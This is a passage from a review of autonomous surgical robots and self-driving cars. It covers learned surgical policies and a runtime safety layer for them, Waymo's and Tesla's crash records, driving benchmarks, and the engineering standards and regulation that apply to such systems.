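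People had planned much of the procedure, so Krieger's "any road" is too generous. They divided the work into 17 steps, using terms from a surgical society's consensus. They also decided that the first clip goes at the bottom of the left tube, the second close to it and the third at the top. After the cut, the robot repeats the sequence on the right tube. People paused the robot's work to load clips and change instruments. SRT-H learned to carry out this plan on organs of different shapes, which is a considerable achievement, but it did not learn the plan's purpose.

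People also did the dissection to expose the two tubes before the robot started. A surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the duct that leads to the gallbladder, and cutting the main duct is among the worst errors in this operation. SRT-H's instructions identify the tubes as "left" and "right", so if the person who exposed them had picked out the wrong structure, the robot could follow every instruction correctly and still injure the patient.

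STAR and SRT-H therefore differ in which part of the task people specified. STAR's engineers specified the geometry of each stitch, and the operator approves the plan. SRT-H's developers specified the order of the work and had the robot learn the geometry by imitation.

### Learning from a surgeon's own instruments

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported the first use of a learned policy to cut tissue with electric current in a living animal. The Chinese University of Hong Kong had earlier tested a policy in a live pig, but only for retraction, picking up gauze and clipping.

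Yee and colleagues recorded their demonstrations with small sensors attached to a surgeon's hand-held instruments, outside the body, rather than with a surgical robot. The sensors measured the instruments' angle, depth and jaw opening. The surgeon performed 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits, about 135 minutes in all. Most were rehearsals without electric current, and one per animal ended with the removal of the appendix. The researchers trained a policy on these recordings and used it to control two general-purpose robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

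The policy completed the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it took 15 to 34 seconds to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring in the second instrument and cut, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a safety check on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the hand-over, before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, so the study shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often.

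Before each run the surgeon positioned the instruments and checked that the starting position resembled the demonstrations, and during the run pressed a key to enter the current phase for the policy. The researchers had trained a network to recognise the phase from video, but with the endoscope used in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of steps. SRT-H's high-level network does a similar job well on its own equipment. A new camera alone can cause enough distribution shift to make phase recognition fail.

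The study also found two familiar problems of imitation learning. The researchers did not tell the policy how far the jaws were open, because a policy given that information learned to keep the jaws closed once they were closed. A driving policy makes the same mistake when it learns to keep a car stationary because it is already stationary. The researchers also compared 31 designs in closed-loop simulation and found that accuracy on recordings was misleading. As they retrained more layers of the image network, its error on recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs that strained the entry point in the abdominal wall rose from 6% to 69%.

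### Learning from surgical video

Chen and colleagues try to avoid needing sensors by using existing videos. Their software fits a computer model of the instrument to each frame to estimate how the instrument moved. For picking up a needle, they combined demonstrations on a practice pad with 500 clips from surgical videos. For cutting in gallbladder removal, they combined 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder with 700 clips. Adding the videos substantially improved results on real animal tissue and in unfamiliar scenes with all three policy networks they tried. All the tests were on artificial or ex vivo tissue.

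The estimated positions were off by an average of 6.3 mm for the needle holder and 9.5 mm for the scissors. Yee and colleagues consider errors of this size too large. When they did not correct for the delays in their own sensors, the depth error rose from about 1.4 mm to 2.7 mm, and the policy lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated runs, down from 81%.

The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues train on movement from one frame to the next, so a constant error cancels out. They also give the video examples half the weight of the accurate demonstrations. The policy still learns precise movement from the demonstrations, and it learns what real tissue looks like from the videos. Video is therefore promising for teaching a policy to handle varied anatomy, but it cannot yet replace accurate recordings of movement.

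### Autonomous and remotely operated robots

News about a robot operating on an animal or a patient is often about a machine that a surgeon steers. The da Vinci is at Level 0, no autonomy, on the scale that Saeidi and colleagues use, because the surgeon makes every movement at the console. A humanoid robot that a surgeon controls remotely is also at Level 0. Such an operation can show that the robot's hands are precise enough and the connection is fast enough, but a person chooses every movement, whereas STAR, SRT-H and the rabbit policy chose their own for at least part of the task.

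### A safety layer for surgical policies

None of these learned policies contains a written rule about which tissue to avoid. *SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy; Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds one as a runtime safety layer, which uses a control barrier function to find the permitted command closest to the policy's own.

The layer has to predict how the instrument will respond to a command. Hu and colleagues train a small network to do this from 100 demonstrations per task. Its predictions contain errors, so they measure the largest error in the predicted velocity, E, and tighten the limit accordingly. If h is the distance to the no-go zone, the rule becomes

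predicted rate of change of h − E ≥ −k × h

With h = 3 mm, k = 1 per second and E = 0.5 mm per second, the instrument may approach at 2.5 mm per second instead of 3. The layer also allows for error in the measured position.

It enforces two limits of this kind. The spatial limit keeps the instrument's tip out of a sphere or cylinder that the researchers placed in the workspace. The behavioural limit keeps the robot within a distance d of some state in the demonstrations, because the network's predictions may be wrong elsewhere. Hu and colleagues set d to 0.5 without giving a unit. If the unit is metres, as it is for the path lengths in the study, this limit would hardly restrict a surgical instrument.

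They tested the layer in simulation on policies trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation. The table shows results for a cylindrical zone, with 60 runs per entry.

| Task and policy | Collisions, no layer | Collisions, with layer | Completed without collision, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up needle, reinforcement | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up needle, imitation | 100% | 5% | 12% |
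| Retrieve gauze, reinforcement | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze, imitation | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Move block, reinforcement | 57% | 0% | 65% |
| Move block, imitation | 100% | 10% | 65% |

The layer prevented most collisions, but the high collision rates without it are little evidence of how dangerous the policies are, because the researchers placed the zones in their paths and the policies had not learned about them. The low completion rates for imitation may have a similar cause to compounding error, since each detour takes the policy away from the movements it learned to copy.

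The 18% is hard to reconcile with the word "guaranteed". Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe, but the proof assumes that the true error never exceeds E. They set E to the largest error in the runs they observe, and a later run can produce a larger one. The proof also assumes that some command always satisfies both limits and that control is continuous, whereas a real controller acts in steps.

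On a real da Vinci research robot, the reinforcement-learning policy entered the zone in all ten trials without the layer and in none of the ten with it. Ten trials without an entry are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. In another test, on an artificial lung, the robot left its planned cutting path to go around a spherical zone and then returned to the path.

### When the zone is in the wrong place

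The proof concerns the sphere, not the artery inside it. Suppose an artery has a radius of 2 mm and engineers surround it with a zone of radius 5 mm. If they place the centre 4 mm from its true position, the tip can come within

5 − 4 = 1 mm

of the artery's true centre, which is 1 mm inside its wall. The layer would still report that the tip was outside the zone. The error terms in the method cover the robot's position and motion but not the position of the anatomy.

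Engineers can enlarge the zone by the largest error they expect. In live pigs, STAR's operator sometimes had to move the tool by about 8 mm to correct a stitch. An allowance of that size would increase the radius from 5 mm to 13 mm, too large for a robot that has to clip the artery or dissect beside it. The zone also restricts only the tip, so the instrument's shaft could press on the artery while the tip stayed outside the zone.

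Moving tissue causes a further problem, because the calculation assumes that h changes only when the instrument moves. In STAR's bench tests, simulated breathing moved the tissue by 3 mm in each direction, 14 times a minute. If that motion were a smooth wave, its top speed would be

2π × 3 × 14/60 ≈ 4.4 mm per second

A tip that held still 2 mm outside the zone would end up 1 mm inside the region the zone was meant to protect, even though every command had passed the layer's checks. Engineers could add the tissue's speed to the calculation, but they would need to measure it continuously. STAR avoids much of the problem with simpler rules. It sews only when the tissue is still and makes a new plan if the tissue has moved more than 3 mm.

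Hu and colleagues plan to have the robot find no-go zones from camera images. The zones could then follow the anatomy, but the safety layer would depend on a perception system that can make mistakes.

Limits on the robot itself are easier to enforce. In the rabbit study, the policy could switch on the current only if its request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, and the operator had armed the system and released an interlock. The robot can check the jaws with its own sensors, and they were closed in all 108 samples recorded while the policy was applying current. A separate rule would have stopped the robot if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point in the abdominal wall, but the largest deviation under the policy's control was 0.84 mm. No rule covered what was between the jaws, so the policy could have met every condition while grasping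 a loop of bowel instead of the appendix.

### Blood, smoke and hidden tissue

A surgical robot can lose sight of the anatomy just when it needs to react. Yee and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best methods for locating an instrument from video, without markers, were accurate to about 3 mm with a clear view. When the view was partly blocked, the error was 5.4 to 12.4 mm. A robot can usually calculate its instrument's position from its joints instead, but it can't locate an artery that way.

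Blood hides tissue and changes its colour. Kim and colleagues used red dye to imitate blood, and SRT-H still performed well although its training had not included any. The dye reproduced the change in colour, but it did not well up from a cut or cover a bleeding vessel. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that policies trained with varied simulated fluids also coped with blood in view. These results are encouraging for light bleeding, but in a haemorrhage the robot would have to find a source it cannot see.

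STAR's fluorescent markers remain visible through blood and thin tissue, but Saeidi and colleagues expect difficulty getting approval to leave them in patients. They therefore trained a network to find the corners of the bowel without markers. Its average error was 2.6 pixels, well within the 11 pixels they allowed. But the test was easy, because the 25 test images came from the same 45-second video of artificial bowel as the training images.

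Smoke, which electric cutting produces, is the least tested of the three. The rabbit policy cut using camera images, but it applied current for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in each animal. In a longer operation, smoke could fill the view and make the images unlike those the policy was trained on.

### What regulators require

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a separate licence for autonomous surgical robots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device by its intended use and its risks. Most surgical robots have reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A robot that decides where to cut has no obvious equivalent, so its maker would probably have to take a more demanding route and run clinical trials.

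US law lets a company seek FDA authorisation in advance for updates to a robot's learned software, including retraining. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application each time. A plan could cover retraining the software to recognise a new endoscope, but an update that let the robot perform a new kind of operation would normally need a new review.

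In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices, and companies need its approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance. The Medical Device Regulation puts certain closed-loop systems, which assess the patient and determine the treatment, in the highest risk class. An autonomous surgical robot could fall into that class. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would add requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight. It also allows changes that the company specified in advance.

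These rules favour designs in which engineers can show what an update affects. If STAR's developers changed the threshold for a new plan from 3 mm to 2 mm, they could test that rule directly. If SRT-H's developers retrained the low-level network to fix a bad clip, they would have to check all 17 steps again. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* argues that clinical use will also need new forms of regulation for decisions that a surgeon and a machine share.

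### What patients can receive in late 2026

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* still classifies most commercial systems as Level 0. Lee and colleagues put most of the robots they reviewed at Level 1, but they count robots that the surgeon controls continuously as Level 1, so the two descriptions largely agree.

Some robots on the market act on their own within a narrow task. Saeidi and colleagues list the TSolution One for milling bone, ARTAS for hair restoration, and the CyberKnife, which directs radiation at tumours under human supervision. Bone holds its shape, and the CyberKnife treats brain and spine tumours enclosed in bone without touching them, so a plan made beforehand stays accurate for longer than it would in the bowel. SRT-H, the rabbit policy and the SSP safety layer are still research systems. Their published tests used simulators,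 artificial tissue, animal organs or live animals, not patients.

Learned policies may first reach patients as assistants. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes camera control and holding tissue out of the way as natural starting points because they relieve the surgeon of routine work without replacing surgical judgement. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tests this approach in a simulated gallbladder operation, where the robot lifts the liver while a surgeon operates, and compares the robot with human assistants of different experience. A badly aimed camera is usually easy to correct, but a retractor that pulls too hard can tear the liver.

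## Crash records, driving benchmarks and vehicle regulation

Learned surgical policies have no record in patients, so evidence about outcomes has to come from self-driving cars. Companies and regulators publish crash counts, and researchers run different driving systems through the same simulated tests.

### Waymo against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

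| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts. The table gives Poisson intervals calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply (about 3, 183 and 80), treating the human crash rate as exact. These intervals cover only random variation in Waymo's crash counts, and the choice of human rate can affect the comparison more than that variation does.

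Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the injury comparison, it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so it multiplies the human rate by 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The other two comparisons do not use the correction.

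The advantage is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 predicted by the human benchmark. It is smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and they make up nearly half of its total.

Other drivers probably caused many of these. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the crashes of all American operators with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. If driverless cars contribute to such collisions by braking abruptly, the ratio makes them look more careful than they are, but Jang found no sign of this.

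### Independent analysis and criticism

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, repeated the comparison without relying on Waymo's choice of crashes. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only the 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

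The results by city agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It found 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the gap between them is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

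Empty cars also make the safety record look better, because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven crashes Jang compared. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer, since airbag deployment depends on the force of the crash.

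Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and drivers of old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's cars over 25 million miles with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Injury claims were 90% lower than for these newer vehicles and 92% lower than for all vehicles, which addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers.

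Waymo's method has passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. But Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and the human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes. Crash rates also omit errors that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

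### Tesla's robotaxis and other end-to-end systems

Tesla's driverless record is less than a hundredth as long. Its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on Tesla's third-quarter results. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports, or about 12 per million miles.

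Many of these were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes incidents such as hitting a pothole at 5 miles per hour and touching an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If no other driverless crash caused an injury, the 95% interval for Tesla's injury rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles, so its robotaxis could be anywhere from much safer than Waymo's to four times as dangerous.

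Both sides have drawn firmer conclusions than this evidence supports. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's cars crashed at eight times the human rate. It divided 14 early crashes, from the period when a safety monitor rode in the car, by an estimated 800,000 miles. But Tesla has to report minor contacts that most people never report, so its rate includes crashes that the human rate leaves out.

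Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). Tesla decided which incidents were notable, and the distance is too short to show much. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for Austin, ordinary drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and have a 29% chance of having none. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) covers an even shorter period.

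Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage, but the published distances suggest the opposite for the driverless cars. These cars had nine crashes in somewhat more than 380,000 miles up to the end of July, and 15 over the next 1.5 million or so. Their crash rate therefore seems to have fallen from around 20 to around 10 per million miles. Neither trend is certain, because Tesla does not publish monthly mileage and there were few crashes.

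A remote operator was driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, a total that includes cars with and without a monitor. Motorhead reports that in four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. These five crashes are weak evidence about how the network drives, but they show that it sometimes needed a person to take over.

Tesla's supervised system has driven much further, but with a person there to correct it. Tesla also compares it with human drivers on a different mix of roads. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA alleging "serious statistical problems" in the company's safety data. The federal records are partly redacted, so they do not resolve the dispute. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes in those records in which one of Tesla's systems was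 reportedly on, but this does not establish that the system caused them.

Other end-to-end systems provide even less crash evidence. Wayve's London cars still have a human driver. Chinese carmakers such as Xpeng and Li Auto sell end-to-end driver assistance in large numbers, but China publishes no crash database like NHTSA's. Baidu, which runs a large Chinese robotaxi service, said in late 2025 that its driverless cars averaged one airbag deployment in about 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. The figure is encouraging, but Baidu's cars also use lidar, and outsiders cannot check the count.

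### Why these records do not test the architecture

Even if Tesla published as much as Waymo, the comparison would not show which design is better, because the two services differ in nearly every other way.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Detailed maps | Yes, as one input among several | Not required |
| Check on the planned path | Separate validation layer | None disclosed |
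| Remote staff | Answer the car's questions | Can also drive the car |
| Driverless mileage | Published by city | Published as a total |

If Waymo's cars prove safer, the reason could be lidar, maps, the validation layer or longer development. Waymo credits a combination of these. Waymo also trains its modules jointly and has been merging them into fewer, larger models, so it is not an example of hand-written driving.

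Systems with similar designs can also have very different records. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, the open-source modular system whose pedestrian rule is easy to read, in simulation and on a test track. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. This shows that readable rules don't guarantee safe driving, but it is little evidence against modular design, because no company had tuned Autoware for a robotaxi service.

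Companies' reporting and towing practices also distort the federal reports. Jang found that Waymo lists a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise always listed a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the reports with no operator gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. A tow is also a poor sign of a serious crash, because companies tow a car that cannot resume driving even when the damage is slight. The automated car was the only one towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's car was towed in 159.

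A controlled comparison of two driving programs would run both in the same car, with the same sensors, streets and remote staff. No company has published such a comparison on public roads at a scale that could measure crashes, so researchers make these comparisons in simulation.

### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

The best-known result comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. Each entry receives the true positions of other road users and drives a simulated car for 15 seconds. nuPlan therefore compares planners but does not test whether a network can drive from camera images.

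*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a very simple planner that follows the centre of the lane. At each step it combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to produce 15 candidate paths. It simulates all 15, assuming that other road users keep their present velocity, scores them for collisions, progress and comfort, and drives the best. The paper compares this planner with a learned one and with a hybrid that uses the rule-based path for the first two seconds and a network to adjust the rest.

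| Planner | Similarity to the human driver's path | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 42 | 92 |
| Learned | 86 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 84 | 92 |

The learned planner predicted the human driver's actions twice as well as the rule-based planner but drove much worse, so low prediction error on recorded driving is weak evidence for choosing a design. The rule-based planner, though simple, also had the advantage of scoring its candidates with a close copy of the benchmark's own formula, which means its designers had written the goal of the test into it.

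The rule-based planner that led the nuPlan benchmark in 2023 kept its lead for about a year. In 2024 Cheng, Chen and Chen's *PLUTO* narrowly overtook it with a planner trained by imitation, though PLUTO also used a rule-based check to choose among its candidate paths. In early 2025 Apple's self-play policy beat every earlier entry. A few months later *CaRL*, by Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, scored 91 using reinforcement learning and a very simple reward function. The 2023 result is still evidence that plain imitation is weak, but it no longer shows that rules plan better than networks.

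Results are also mixed on tests that include perception. Adding written limits to the end-to-end network TFv6 lowered its score by about 4 percentage points on Bench2Drive but raised it by nearly 11 on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. The best performer is currently a purely end-to-end system when the test resembles its training and a hybrid otherwise.

The network's architecture may not be the main reason for such scores. TFv6 came from the LEAD project, which changed the simulated expert that the network learns from. Earlier experts reacted to things that the network's sensors could not detect, such as a car hidden behind a lorry. Guan and colleagues conclude that an expert with realistic sensing that drives a little more cautiously can train a network better than a perfect expert can. They also warn that the controller that follows the planned path, or a safety wrapper around it, can hide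 a weak policy. They would compare scores only between systems tested under the same protocol.

### A score is a specification

Somebody has to define good driving before a benchmark can measure it. For years, the standard driving score in CARLA was the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that finishes its route and hits one pedestrian therefore scores

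100 × 0.5 = 50

while a car that finishes and runs two red lights without hitting anyone scores

100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49

Few people would rank the two drives in that order. A developer who picks the version with the higher score accepts the ranking anyway.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, takes recorded scenes and works out what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds. Other road users do not react. The main score in its first version is

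score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

where each term is normally between 0 and 1. A path that causes a collision with another road user scores zero however much progress it makes, so that term works like a rule at the top of a rulebook. The terms in brackets are traded against one another, like the weights in Elluswamy's puddle example. A smooth path that makes half the possible progress scores (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.79. A path that makes full progress but brakes harshly scores (5 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.83, so the formula prefers harsh braking.

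NAVSIM took its scoring method from the rule-based planner that won in 2023, and some developers now train networks to predict the score. Those networks may contain no driving rules, but part of their training objective is a formula that people wrote. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset instead uses human raters' judgments of possible paths in rare situations. These judgments capture more of what people want, but they are harder to inspect and may not match the law.

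### What the engineering standards require

Regulators and customers cannot rely on benchmark scores, so they often ask whether a company has followed an engineering standard. The four main standards are not themselves laws, and they do not require either a modular or an end-to-end design.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers grade each hazard by severity (S, up to 3), exposure (E, up to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (C, up to 3). A total of 10 gives the strictest level, D, and a total of 7 gives the least strict, A. A car with no driver tends to score high on C because nobody is there to take over.

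ISO 26262 prescribes a development process, parts of which fit neural networks badly. At the strictest level, it strongly recommends tests that exercise every branch of a program. A network performs the same multiplications on every image, so a test with a single image can run nearly all of its code but show almost nothing about how it drives. However, the standard lets engineers divide a strict requirement between independent components, so that an explicit monitor meets the full requirement and the network meets a lower one. An end-to-end system could therefore comply most easily when combined with such a monitor, provided that the monitor is independent of the network.

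ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. The network that mistook a painted wall for open road, for example, had no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448 requires engineers to find the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the known hazards, and show that few unknown ones remain. An end-to-end system can comply because the standard requires evidence about outcomes. However, its developers have to rely more on testing, since they cannot examine a perception module separately and list what it confuses.

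ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the road-vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned component and its training data, check that the data meet them, and keep monitoring after release. Developers of end-to-end systems can do this, but they have to write down what the data must contain. Part of the system's specification then moves from the code to the dataset, as when Tesla removed rolling stops from its recordings.

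UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its operation. The company states its claims and gives evidence for each, and an independent assessor looks for gaps. The case must address a list of topics, but the company chooses the methods and the pass marks. UL 4600 is the most open of the four to end-to-end learning. The assessor faces the hardest question, which is how much evidence is enough for a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

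### United Nations rules

Most countries outside North America and China base vehicle approval on regulations agreed at the United Nations. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, turns part of the goal into a formula. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. Like RSS, the formula applies to any design, so an end-to-end network could pass, though its maker would still have to explain the system's safety concept to the approval authority.

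Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that a driver supervises. Its requirements aim to keep the driver attentive and the system within its limits. Tesla has shown that a largely learned system can gain European approval, partly through exemptions from the standard rules. By October 2026, its supervised system was reportedly available in nine EU countries.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of much broader rules for driverless vehicles. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on performance in service. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and it does not prescribe an architecture.

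### The United States

Under American law, a manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards and does not need government approval before selling them. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of them tests whether software can drive, so an end-to-end system faces no special obstacle.

The difficulty is more often with the vehicle. Tesla's driverless Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and some federal standards are written for cars that have both. 苏 reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car, with a reply due by 30 October.

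Federal regulators act mostly after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, and it requires companies to report crashes. IIHS considers this reporting too weak to monitor a large expansion, since companies need not report their mileage. States decide who may operate without a driver, and their rules differ. Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas but, as Motorhead notes, cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, where Waymo and Zoox can.

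### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines its goal by outcomes. The government must write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle must also drive legally, which the Act defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, driverless taxi services can apply for permits under the part of the system that opened in 2026.

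An end-to-end system could meet this test because the Act allows a small rate of error and does not require readable rules. But imitating ordinary drivers will not be enough where most of them break the law, as they do at American stop signs.

The British standard of a careful and competent driver is also higher than the human average in the published crash comparisons, because such a driver is sober and watching the road. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, which is closer to the British standard. Waymo has not produced a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.
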